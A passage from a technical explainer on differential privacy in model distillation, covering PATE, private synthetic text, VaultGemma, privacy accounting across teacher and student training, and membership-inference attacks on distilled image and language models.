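Every label from the teachers adds to the total ε. At the same noise level, a simple bound that ignores the votes gives an ε of about 26 for 1,000 labels at δ = 10⁻⁶. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe the general rule that enough answers about a database will reveal sensitive information, however harmless each one looks. PATE therefore has the teachers label a fixed number of examples and gives users the student, which can answer any number of questions without raising ε. The MNIST student had 9,000 public images but needed labels for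 only 100, because it also learned from the unlabelled ones.

Serving the teachers directly also risks revealing their votes. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Jiaqi Wang, 2024) shows that an attacker can send the same query to a PATE ensemble many times and reconstruct the vote counts from how often each answer comes back. The attack could infer the education level of the person in the query from the votes of an ensemble that predicted income. This doesn't violate DP, which protects the people in the training data. More noise made the attack more successful because the answers varied more.

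The vote-based ε also depends on the private data, so the developer can't publish it without adding noise. The ε values in the 2016 paper do not include this noise. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) showed how to publish a noisy version and found that doing so increased ε by less than 50%.

### PATE's results and its record since

The 2018 version also checks, with noise, whether the leading class has enough votes, and releases no label if it fails the check. The check has a cost for every query, but it avoids the expensive split votes, which are also the ones most likely to produce a wrong label. Papernot and colleagues reported these results:

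| Dataset | Version | Labels released | ε | Student's accuracy | Non-private accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, digits | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, digits | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph, 150 symbols | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

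The privacy guarantee covers only the private records, not the student's inputs. In these experiments, the "public" inputs came from the same source as the private ones, for instance from the other part of the test set. A hospital whose public images look different from its patients' scans would probably lose more accuracy.

In 2016, PATE was ahead of DP-SGD, which had reached 97% on MNIST at an ε of 8. Later comparisons mostly favour DP-SGD. *DPMLBench* (2023) found that PATE did not balance privacy and accuracy better than plain DP-SGD in most of the settings tested. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) compared variants of both methods that give different people an ε of 1, 2 or 3, and pretrained the DP-SGD model on PATE's public data to make the comparison fair. PATE was about one percentage point better on MNIST, but on SVHN it reached 63–66%, against 74–75% for DP-SGD.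 The paper attributes the SVHN result to the task being harder and to each PATE teacher being trained on only a fraction of the data.

PATE still has some advantages. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) found that it reduces accuracy for under-represented groups less than DP-SGD does. Ganev (2021), in a paper also titled *DP-SGD vs PATE*, found the same for image generators, although PATE completely failed to learn some parts of the data when the imbalance was large. PATE also suits data already split among separate holders, such as hospitals that can't pool their records.

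The 2018 version replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, but *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) found that the two give PATE nearly the same trade-off. The vote check may therefore explain more of the 2018 improvement than the type of noise does.

### Synthetic text from a private generator

PATE is poorly suited to text because the privacy loss grows with every token the teachers vote on. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) calls this impractical for large-scale synthesis. The usual alternative is to fine-tune a pretrained language model on private text with DP-SGD and have it generate a synthetic dataset. Because the model satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, so do the dataset and every student trained on it.

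Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 1.9 million Yelp reviews at ε = 4. They put each review's business type and star rating before its text so they could later request, say, a five-star review of a bar. They generated 100,000 reviews with the fine-tuned model and used them to train one student to predict the rating and another to predict the business type.

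| Training data for the student | Rating | Business type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real reviews, no privacy | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Synthetic reviews, no privacy | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Synthetic reviews, ε = 4 | 69.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.9 million real reviews, student trained with DP at ε = 4 | 70.1% | 76.4% |

Most of the accuracy loss came from using synthetic text at all, and privacy added at most 1.5 points to it. Training each student directly with DP gave slightly better accuracy, but the total ε for the two students would then be above 4, and a third student would raise it further. With the synthetic reviews, ε stays at 4 for any number of students.

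This guarantee has a small gap. Yue and colleagues generated reviews in exactly the proportions of business types and ratings found in the private data, which uses that data a second time without adding noise. They acknowledge this and point out that noisy proportions would use little of the privacy budget.

In *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023), students trained on the synthetic text sometimes did better than students trained with DP on the real data. The generator had 8 billion parameters, and the best version used LoRA, which trained only about 20 million added parameters. The table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews, with ε = 1 in the private rows. BERT is a pretrained language model, and the small network started from random weights.

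| Training data for the student | BERT | Small network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real reviews, no privacy | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Real reviews, student trained with DP | 88.6% | 69.3% |
| Synthetic, all generator weights trained | 79.1% | 64.7% |
| Synthetic, LoRA | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the small network's gain to the generator's pretraining on public text, since the synthetic reviews carry over some of that knowledge. They suspect that LoRA helps because training fewer parameters adds less noise in total. Generating more synthetic text also helps, with no further loss of privacy. With another version of the generator, the small network's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.8% when the synthetic dataset had six times as many reviews as the original instead of the same number.

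Reviews are an easy case, because the web is full of them. Sun and colleagues tested nine medical, financial and legal datasets at ε between 0.5 and 4. One task was to label short scientific texts on cancer. A student trained on the real texts had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) of 71.7. A student trained on synthetic text from a fine-tuned generator scored 48.2 without privacy and 11.6 at ε = 4, barely above the 9.1 from always choosing the most common label. The dataset has about 10,000 records, and the Yelp set has nearly 200 times as many. It is harder to hide one record in a smaller dataset. Quality also fell more on datasets less like the generator's pretraining text.

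Most of these students are classifiers, which can tolerate clumsy training text. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) examined length, vocabulary and grammar. Yue and colleagues also noticed that their private generators wrote shorter reviews. A student trained to write would probably learn these faults.

The text can also be made private without fine-tuning. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) describes private evolution, in which a public model writes candidate texts and refines them over several rounds using feedback from the private texts. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) instead adds noise to averages of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, and turns the results back into text. The student inherits the guarantee in the same way, as long as noise protects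 every use of the private texts.

### VaultGemma and private pretraining

A private generator protects the people in its fine-tuning set but not those in its pretraining data. Google used DP-SGD throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the largest Gemma 2 model, with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

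The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one, so it doesn't directly protect a person or a whole document. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If Ana's 3,000-token essay fills three sequences and appears twice, applying the DP inequality once for each of the six sequences gives ε = 12, which allows a probability ratio of about 160,000. δ is also fairly loose. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so δ is slightly more than one over the number of sequences instead of far below it.

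In practice, the model seems to leak much less than these bounds allow. When Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. The same test detected memorisation in every non-private Gemma model.

The loss of quality is large:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B (2019), not private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
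| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, so differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. Factual recall suffers most, as expected, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single text.

Suppose a company has VaultGemma write a million product descriptions and trains a student on them from random initial weights. The student has the same ε and δ as VaultGemma for every sequence in VaultGemma's pretraining data. If the student starts from Gemma 3's weights instead, the guarantee covers only what it learns through VaultGemma, and Gemma 3 may have memorised the same documents. The guarantee also doesn't cover any customer records in the company's prompts or the data used for VaultGemma's tokenizer, which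 Google built without DP.

### Whether public data is really public

PATE needs public inputs, and most private generators start from a model pretrained on the web without DP. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling such models private. Their example is Peter W., a real person whose phone number GPT-2 could complete because it had appeared in an online document. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1, the model may still give out Peter's number. The guarantee would still hold, because ε covers only the messages, but that is unlikely to satisfy Peter. GPT-2's training data also included text that was online without its writers' knowledge, such as a chat log of several thousand messages.

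Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do further harm with information that is already online by spreading it far beyond its original context, as someone does by collecting a stranger's scattered details and posting them together. They also doubt that explaining to the public what DP covers would solve the problem, because people would have to keep track of two classes of data when DP is hard enough to explain with one. They suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources, or on data whose owners have consented.

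The objection doesn't affect the proof, which covers only the fine-tuning records. But a developer who claims differential privacy should name the protected dataset and say that the pretraining data has no protection. Pretraining with DP, as Google did with VaultGemma, answers the objection more fully, but the resulting model would be only about as good as VaultGemma.

Private records may also be in the pretraining data, where the guarantee doesn't cover them. Kurakin and colleagues found IMDB reviews in the pretraining data of GPT-2, which earlier papers had used to make "private" versions of IMDB. For their own generator, they removed any pretraining passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the private datasets. This removes exact copies but can miss paraphrases.

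Sun and colleagues tested the effect of such overlap. Students trained on the synthetic text performed up to 3.4% better when the generator had already seen more of the private records. Membership inference on that text also sometimes succeeded more often than the stated ε allows, and they think exposure during pretraining might explain this. A developer who measures accuracy on a well-known public dataset may therefore overestimate the quality and privacy to expect on real hospital notes.

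Even when the public and private data share no records, they may be so alike that private training adds little. Tramèr and colleagues point out that every class in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, also exists in ImageNet, a common pretraining set. CLIP, a model pretrained on web images, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on it, and so at ε = 0. *Exploring the Benefits of Visual Prompting in Differential Privacy* (2023) later used PATE to reach 99.17% on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 1, but its teachers were built on publicly pretrained models, so much of that accuracy may come from public data.

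How much public pretraining helps on sensitive data is still in dispute. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses for privately fine-tuned language models, and *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) finds that they appear to do well even when the private text differs from the pretraining text. It adds that the more similar the two sets are, the more dubious it is to assume that the public data is harmless. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which private fine-tuning came close to the best non-private results, although that work did not include a comparison without pretraining. Sun and colleagues' results on specialist text point the other way. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), which tests tables of records, the benefit varied by dataset. Public pretraining raised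 a private classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by up to 0.11 on one dataset and by at most 0.01 on another.

Tramèr and colleagues also worry that the best private models are too large to run on a phone, so users have to send their own messages to a company's server. They suggest distillation. A small student trained only on the large model's outputs keeps that model's privacy guarantee and can run on the user's device.

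## Counting the privacy cost when a later stage uses private data again

A student keeps its teacher's privacy guarantee unchanged only if its training doesn't use the private records again. Developers often do reuse them, because they are usually the most relevant inputs for querying the teacher. The student's guarantee then depends on which of the two training stages added noise and whether the same people's records were used in both.

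Let ε₁ be the privacy level of the teacher's training and ε₂ that of the student's, calculated as if the teacher were fixed in advance. Four arrangements are common:

| Teacher's training | Student's training | Student's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DP, on D | DP-SGD, on D | At most ε₁ + ε₂ |
| DP, on D₁ | DP-SGD, on D₂, with nobody in both | ε₁ for people in D₁, ε₂ for people in D₂ |
| DP, on D | No noise, with records from D as the transfer set | None |
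| No noise, on D | DP-SGD, on D | None |

### The same people in both stages

Suppose both stages use D and, for simplicity, δ is 0. The probability of getting a particular teacher t and then a particular student s is

Pr[t, s | D] = Pr[t | D] · Pr[s | t, D]

≤ e^ε₁ · Pr[t | D′] · e^ε₂ · Pr[s | t, D′]

= e^(ε₁ + ε₂) · Pr[t, s | D′]

The middle line requires the student's training to satisfy ε₂-DP for every teacher that the first stage might produce. DP-SGD meets this requirement because, with the teacher fixed, Ana's record affects only its own gradient. Discarding the teacher afterwards is post-processing, so the bound also holds for the student alone.

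*Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the basic composition rule, under which k stages that are each (ε, δ)-private have a total of (kε, kδ). Two stages at ε = 2 therefore give ε = 4, which raises the largest permitted probability ratio from 7.4 to 55.

Basic composition is pessimistic because it assumes that both stages can have their largest privacy loss in the same run. With Gaussian noise, large losses are rare, and two at once are rarer still. Gaussian DP takes this into account. It describes a stage by a number μ, such that telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. Over several stages, the squares add:

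μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²)

A Gaussian stage with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ ≈ 0.50. Two such stages together have μ ≈ 0.71, which converts back to ε ≈ 2.8 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Basic composition gives ε = 4 at the same δ.

The total privacy loss is harder to calculate when a pipeline mixes different kinds of noise. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* that converting every stage to one common measure loses precision, and they provide tools that track the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead. A developer should therefore keep each stage's noise settings, since the final ε and δ alone may not be enough for the tighter calculation.

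### DPKD, a private teacher and a private student

Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Model Compression*, call this arrangement DPKD. Their theorem bounds the total privacy loss by composing the losses from three steps: training the teacher, initialising the student (if that uses private data) and training the student. They tested DPKD with BERT on four language-understanding tasks, keeping the total ε below 4.25. The students had 6 layers, half as many as BERT.

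| Model | Teacher | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, 12 layers | None | 85.2% |
| 6 layers, copied from BERT | None | 80.0% |
| 6 layers, copied from BERT | BERT, trained with DP | 80.3% |
| 6 layers, copied from BERT | BERT Large, trained with DP | 79.5% |
| 6 layers, copied from BERT | BERT, trained without DP | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT, 6 layers, pretrained on public data | None | 81.9% |
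| DistilBERT, 6 layers, pretrained on public data | BERT, trained with DP | 81.5% |

The private teacher raised the copied student's score by only 0.3 points and lowered DistilBERT's by 0.4. Training the teacher also took a third of the total training. On one task, for example, the teacher trained for 25 passes over the data and its student for 50, while the student without a teacher trained for all 75. Both setups used the same noise level, so their total ε was the same.

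The student with the non-private teacher has no privacy guarantee. Mireshghallah and colleagues included it to see how much a better method could gain by not using privacy budget on the teacher. The gain was 0.8 points, so a private teacher wasn't the main obstacle in these experiments. Removing half of BERT's individual weights during private training averaged 83.5%, better than any distillation they tried.

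### Different people in each stage

Suppose the teacher learns from D₁ and the student from D₂, and nobody is in both. Ana is in D₁, so her record can reach the student only through the teacher. For her, the student's training is post-processing, and her guarantee is ε₁. Ben is in D₂, so the teacher is the same with or without him, and his guarantee is ε₂. The guarantee that covers everyone is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂.

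Noise in the student's training doesn't replace noise in the teacher's. If the teacher were trained without DP, Ben would still have his ε₂ guarantee, but Ana would have none.

The rule also depends on how the developer defines neighbouring datasets. In the argument above, they differ by the addition or removal of one person, but some definitions replace one record with another. Suppose patients under 50 go into D₁ and the rest into D₂. Changing Ana's age from 49 to 50 then alters both datasets, and *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) shows that taking the larger ε is no longer valid in general. Publishing the total number of records has ε = 0 under replacement, because the total never changes, but publishing the number in each part reveals that someone has moved.

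*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that the rule does hold if the developer makes a separate claim for each part. It also states that an algorithm with a given ε under adding or removing a record has at most 2ε under replacing one, because a replacement is one removal and one addition.

### A private teacher and a student trained without noise

A DP teacher doesn't protect records that are also used to train the student. For example, a teacher that gives every input the same label, whatever its training data, has ε = 0. But if the developer uses D as the transfer set and the student stores its training inputs, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, anyone with the student can look up Ana's record. They find it with probability 1 if she was in D and 0 if she wasn't, so the student doesn't satisfy DP for any finite ε.

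The developer can add noise to the student's training and count the privacy loss from both stages, or replace the private inputs with public or synthetic ones. Flemings and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation*, used synthetic inputs in a method called DistilDP. They trained a teacher with DP-SGD, used it to generate up to 400,000 texts, and trained the student on those texts and the teacher's probabilities for them. Because the student never saw the private texts, the teacher's training could use the whole privacy budget. They acknowledge that the method still leaks the exact mix of categories in the private data, which they used to prompt the teacher, as Yue and colleagues had done.

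In *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to making a small synthetic image set that can stand in for a private one. Earlier methods queried the private images at every step of optimising the synthetic ones, so more steps meant more noise. Zheng and colleagues instead collected a fixed number of noisy measurements first, then reused them for any number of steps. This and a second change that reduced the effect of the noise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 percentage points at 50 synthetic images per class.

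### An ordinary teacher and a student trained with DP-SGD

This arrangement has no privacy guarantee, though it is easy to mistake for a private one because the released model was trained with DP-SGD. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that the teacher's soft labels depend on the entire dataset, so clipping and noise in the student's training are not enough.

DP-SGD limits each example's gradient to length C and adds noise to the sum of the gradients in a batch. If Ana's record affects only its own gradient, removing it changes the sum by at most C, and the developer chooses the noise to hide a change of that size. If the teacher also learned from Ana's record, removing it may change the soft labels of every other example in the batch. With C = 1 and a batch of 1,024, as in the BERT experiments, each of the other 1,023 gradients could change by up to 2. The sum could then change by up to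 2,047, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.

In practice, one record probably changes a teacher very little, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews correctly if Ana's record is missing from its training data and swaps "positive" and "negative" if it is present. A student trained with DP-SGD on thousands of these labels learns whichever rule the teacher used, so its predictions reveal whether Ana's record was in the teacher's data. The privacy software would still report the intended ε, because it counts only the noise and the training steps and doesn't account for where the labels came from.

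### What DP-OPD's teacher was trained on

*DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies DP-SGD only to the student and keeps the teacher frozen. About half of the training steps are on-policy, meaning the student trains on its own continuation of a prompt taken from a private record. In the other steps, it trains on the text of the record. Generating continuations doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because each one depends on one record and on the current student, whose earlier updates DP-SGD has already accounted for.

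They argue that the teacher adds no privacy loss because it is frozen, is used only inside the training process and is never released. Those reasons aren't enough, since all three could also be true of the teacher that swaps its labels. The guarantee depends on the paper's separate assumption that the teacher is public or learned from data independent of the private corpus.

The teacher in the experiments is GPT-2 Large, a public pretrained model, and the paper mentions no fine-tuning on either of the private datasets, Yelp reviews and patent abstracts. If the teacher was not fine-tuned on them, the student's ε of 2 is valid for any individual training record that was not also in GPT-2's pretraining data. Some overlap is plausible because both datasets consist of public text, like the IMDB reviews that Kurakin and colleagues found in pretraining data. The overlap can be large. Sun and colleagues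 estimate that about half the training texts in their cancer dataset were in a pretraining corpus.

A company that copies the method might first fine-tune the teacher on its own customer records to make it more useful. The student would then have no privacy guarantee unless that step added noise. Even if the company used DP-SGD for both the teacher's fine-tuning and the student's training, the privacy losses from the two steps would add up.

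The results below are perplexities, which measure how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. All students are DistilGPT-2 with a total ε of 2. Khadem and colleagues took the first three rows from Flemings and Annavaram.

| Method | Where the noise goes | Yelp | Patents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP-SGD without a teacher | Student | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| DPKD | Teacher (ε = 1) and student (ε = 1) | 46.16 | 41.20 |
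| DistilDP | Teacher | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| DP-OPD | Student | 41.68 | 30.63 |

The patent comparison is less clear than it looks, partly because DP-OPD had 200,000 training abstracts and the other methods had 150,000. Khadem and colleagues also tried five values of a setting that controls how the student's probabilities are compared with the teacher's, and the perplexities ranged from 30.63 to 34.31. The figure in the table matches the best of the five, and the other four are worse than DistilDP's. The stated ε covers a single training run and does not account for the search over these values.

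### Data-free distillation and whose records the noise protects

A developer may have a teacher trained without DP but no longer have its training data. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting such a teacher into a private student. A generator produces synthetic images, the teacher and student both classify them, and the method adds noise to the signal used to correct the student's answers. The student and generator receive information from the teacher only through this noisy signal.

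The private records here are those in the teacher's training set, and removing Ana's record could change the teacher's answer to every invented image. A valid proof must therefore count the privacy loss from every answer. In the version for protecting whole records, Liu and colleagues add up this loss over all queries to the teacher, and they limit how much each signal can change, however much the teacher changes. With enough noise, this would protect Ana.

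However, the noise in their method is smaller than the noise in their proof. The proof uses a standard deviation of σ, but the method's formula multiplies σ by a bound β. They use a β of 0.001 in the strictest settings, which makes the noise 1,000 times smaller. The privacy loss from each query grows with the inverse square of the noise, so it would be a million times higher than in the theorem.

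The reported accuracy also suggests a problem. Because the proof allows for any change to the teacher, the student would have to reveal almost nothing about which teacher it learned from. Suppose ten teachers for handwritten digits differ only in how they name the classes. One is correct, another calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 2, and so on. The method's reported accuracy is 96% at ε = 1, and it should copy any of the ten equally well, because the names are arbitrary. But at ε = 1, a result that is almost certain with one teacher must have a probability of at least 37% with every other. A student of the correct teacher would therefore have to match each of the ten naming schemes at least 37% of the time, which is impossible because those probabilities add up to 370%. One person's record changes a teacher far less than renaming its classes does, so the student may leak little about Ana, but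 the paper gives no bound on that smaller change.

A second version protects only labels. It sometimes replaces the teacher's label with a random one, and at ε = 1 with ten classes it keeps the original label 23% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of synthetic data has no effect on privacy. Their proof compares two synthetic datasets that differ in one image's label, so the guarantee covers the label of one synthetic image, not a real person's record. If Ana's record can change all the labels, the privacy losses add up, and 1,000 labels at ε = 1 each give a total of ε = 1,000 by basic composition. A student can average out the noise over many labels and learn the teacher's rule.

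### The cost of tuning

Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before a training run, such as the learning rate or the distillation temperature. Developers usually try several values and keep the best model. If the trials use private data, they add to the privacy loss, even if nobody sees the rejected models. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) says this added loss is "often totally ignored". Mireshghallah and colleagues, for example, tried four learning rates but calculated ε from the length of a single run. Four runs at ε = 4.25 have a total ε of 17 under basic composition.

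Releasing the best of k runs can raise the privacy loss from ε to as much as kε, but making the number of runs random can reduce this to a small multiple of ε. For example, suppose a training run produces a bad model with probability 50% on D and 25% on D′, a ratio of 2. If the developer does ten runs and releases the best model, it is bad only if all ten are, so the ratio becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the developer instead stops after each run with probability 10%, the average is still ten runs, but a bad release is more likely because the developer may stop early. Its probability is 9.1% on D and 3.2% on D′, a ratio of 2.8.

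*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) reports that the tuning procedures it analyses may double or triple the privacy parameter ε. If a teacher and a student each have ε = 2 before tuning, and tuning triples both values, basic composition gives a total of 12.

Several methods reduce the cost further:

- *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023) tunes on a random subset of the private data and uses the chosen values for the full run.
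- Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, let the developer search for a model that is accurate enough, including over ε itself, and at most double the original budget. Their guarantee is ex-post.
- *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reserves half of its total μ for choosing the learning rate. Because squares add in Gaussian DP, this leaves 87% of μ for the final run, not 50%.
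- *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) calculates a large model's settings from those of a smaller one without looking at the data again. The transfer is free, but any search on private data for the smaller model's settings still counts.

The simplest option is to tune on data other than the private data. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) chose its learning rate and batch size on a separate synthetic dataset, so tuning did not increase ε. Its privacy statement is also a good example for other developers, because it names the steps ε covers, the output it applies to and the unit it protects, which is all the data belonging to one user, such as a patient.

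### People who appear in several stages

Two datasets can share no records and still contain data about the same people. *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (2022) gives an example in which one person's presence can affect 365 separate databases. If each database had its own release at ε = 0.1, that person's total ε would be 36.5 under basic composition.

Suppose a hospital trains a teacher on its 2023 records at ε = 2 and a student on its 2024 records at ε = 3. It also uses the 2024 records to choose the student's learning rate, with a private search at ε = 1. All three figures are per record. By basic composition, with δ left out, four patients have these totals:

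| Patient | 2023 records | 2024 records | Total ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 3 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 10 |

The software for the student's final run would report ε = 3, which is the wrong total for all four. The hospital could promise every patient a total ε of at most 4 by matching patients across the two years, removing from the 2024 data anyone who was in the 2023 data, and keeping at most two records per person in the 2023 data and one in the 2024 data.

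## Measuring leakage when the teacher was not trained privately

Many developers distil a teacher trained without differential privacy and rely on distillation itself to protect the training data. Researchers who attacked students trained this way found that distillation lowers the average leakage but leaves some records almost as exposed as they were in the teacher, even though the student never sees those records.

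### What the data-processing inequality allows

Suppose the private data D can reach the student only through the teacher. The data-processing inequality states that the student then carries no more information about D than the teacher does:

I(D; student) ≤ I(D; teacher)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The same holds for membership inference, because anyone with the teacher's full weights could train the student themselves. The best possible attack on the teacher is therefore at least as good as the best one on the student.

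This ceiling is useful only if the teacher leaks little. A teacher trained without noise may have memorised whole records, and the student could then reveal them too without exceeding the ceiling. If the transfer set contains private records, the student can leak more than the teacher.

The inequality also compares the best possible attacks, which may not be the ones real attackers use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message containing an opponent's plans. Decrypting the message adds no information in the information-theoretic sense, but it makes the information usable.

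Training a student can have a similar effect. Suppose Ana's record shifts the teacher's answer to each of 100 queries by a tenth of the normal variation between training runs. An attacker who sees one of these answers can guess whether her record was in the data with 52% accuracy. If the variation is independent across queries and the student effectively averages the 100 answers, an attacker who sees one answer from the student can guess with 69% accuracy. The inequality still holds, because an attacker with all 100 teacher answers could average them too.

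### Membership inference on distilled image models

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much distillation protects the teacher's training data. In their main experiment, they removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, then trained the teacher on 30,000 of the remaining photos and the student on the other 14,725. The student learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

The attack is a likelihood-ratio test. To find out whether a photo was in the training data, the attacker trains many models, half with the photo and half without it. The attacker records each model's logit for the photo's correct class, fits a bell curve to each group, and checks which curve better fits the logit from the model under attack. Suppose the logits average 6 with the photo and 4 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A logit of 5.5 is 2.7 times as likely if the photo was in the data as if it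 was not.

The attacker repeats the whole pipeline to attack a student, training teachers, distilling them into students and comparing those students. Jagielski and colleagues used 100 models to fit the curves and ran the attack on over 1,000 models, which let them measure the attack's accuracy for each photo separately.

On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, but for many photos its accuracy hardly changed. For the 5% of records that benefited least, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on a dataset of purchases and less than 4 on one of hospital stays. The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student. A hospital that looked only at the average could conclude that distillation protects patients even though some get almost no protection.

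### How a record reaches the student through other inputs

The student was never trained on the teacher's photos, so information about them must have reached it through the teacher's answers on other images. Jagielski and colleagues designed a second attack that uses only those answers. For each private photo, the attack selects the ten student images whose predictions change most when the photo is in the teacher's training data. It then measures the logit for the private photo's class on those ten images, regardless of what they show.

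One private photo showed a red parrot, labelled "bird". From predictions on ten other images, the attack could determine with 73% accuracy whether the parrot photo had been in the training data. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and a teacher trained on the parrot photo assigned them a slightly higher probability of being birds. A student trained on those predictions learns the same pattern.

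The attack on the finished student worked better than this attack on the answers used to train it. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training combines the answers in a way that makes the information easier to extract, as in the averaging example above.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) studies the same route with random labels. Random labels follow no pattern, so a student that predicts unseen labels better than chance must be drawing on what the teacher memorized.

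The simplest case is a linear teacher. Suppose it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The developer queries it at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets scores of 2 and −1. These are the teacher's two weights, so the student can compute the teacher's answer at any input. If Ana's record is at (1, 3), the score is −1 and the answer is "no", and the student can work this out even though the developer never queried that point. With hard labels, the student would learn only that the first weight is positive and the second negative, which doesn't determine the answer at (1, 3).

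The same thing happens at larger sizes. A linear teacher with 1,600 weights can memorise about 3,100 random labels. Behrens and Zdeborová trained one to memorise about 2,000 and gave the student the teacher's scores on 80% of the examples, just enough to solve for all the weights. The student then labelled the remaining 20% with at least 99% accuracy.

They also tried GPT-2, with 6,000 random number sequences and 1,000 possible labels. Students that saw the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly labelled 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest. Random guessing would label 0.1% correctly. These students had the same architecture as their teacher and the data were artificial, so the percentages don't predict what a small student would learn about real records.

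Much of this information was in the small probabilities. In a smaller network, setting the lowest entries of each soft label to zero made students worse at recovering the hidden labels. Keeping only the most likely answers, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, may therefore reduce this kind of leakage. However, the experiment did not use a language model.

A low temperature has a similar effect because it makes soft labels more like hard ones. When Jagielski and colleagues lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, their attack identified about a quarter as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Removing near-duplicates also reduced leakage. When they put the near-duplicates back, leakage rose for photos that had a copy among the student's images.

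### Membership inference on distilled language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, ran seven membership tests on students trained with six distillation methods. They split a set of written instructions and answers into two halves of 5,500 pairs each, one for the teacher and one for the student, and checked that the halves had no duplicates. The teachers were GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

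They report each test's AUC for distinguishing members from non-members, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of the strongest tests compares the model's loss on a text with an unrelated model's loss, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Its AUC was 0.98 on the GPT-2 XL teacher and about 0.68 on the largest student, averaged over the six methods. For the OPT teacher and its largest student, the figures were 0.96 and about 0.69.

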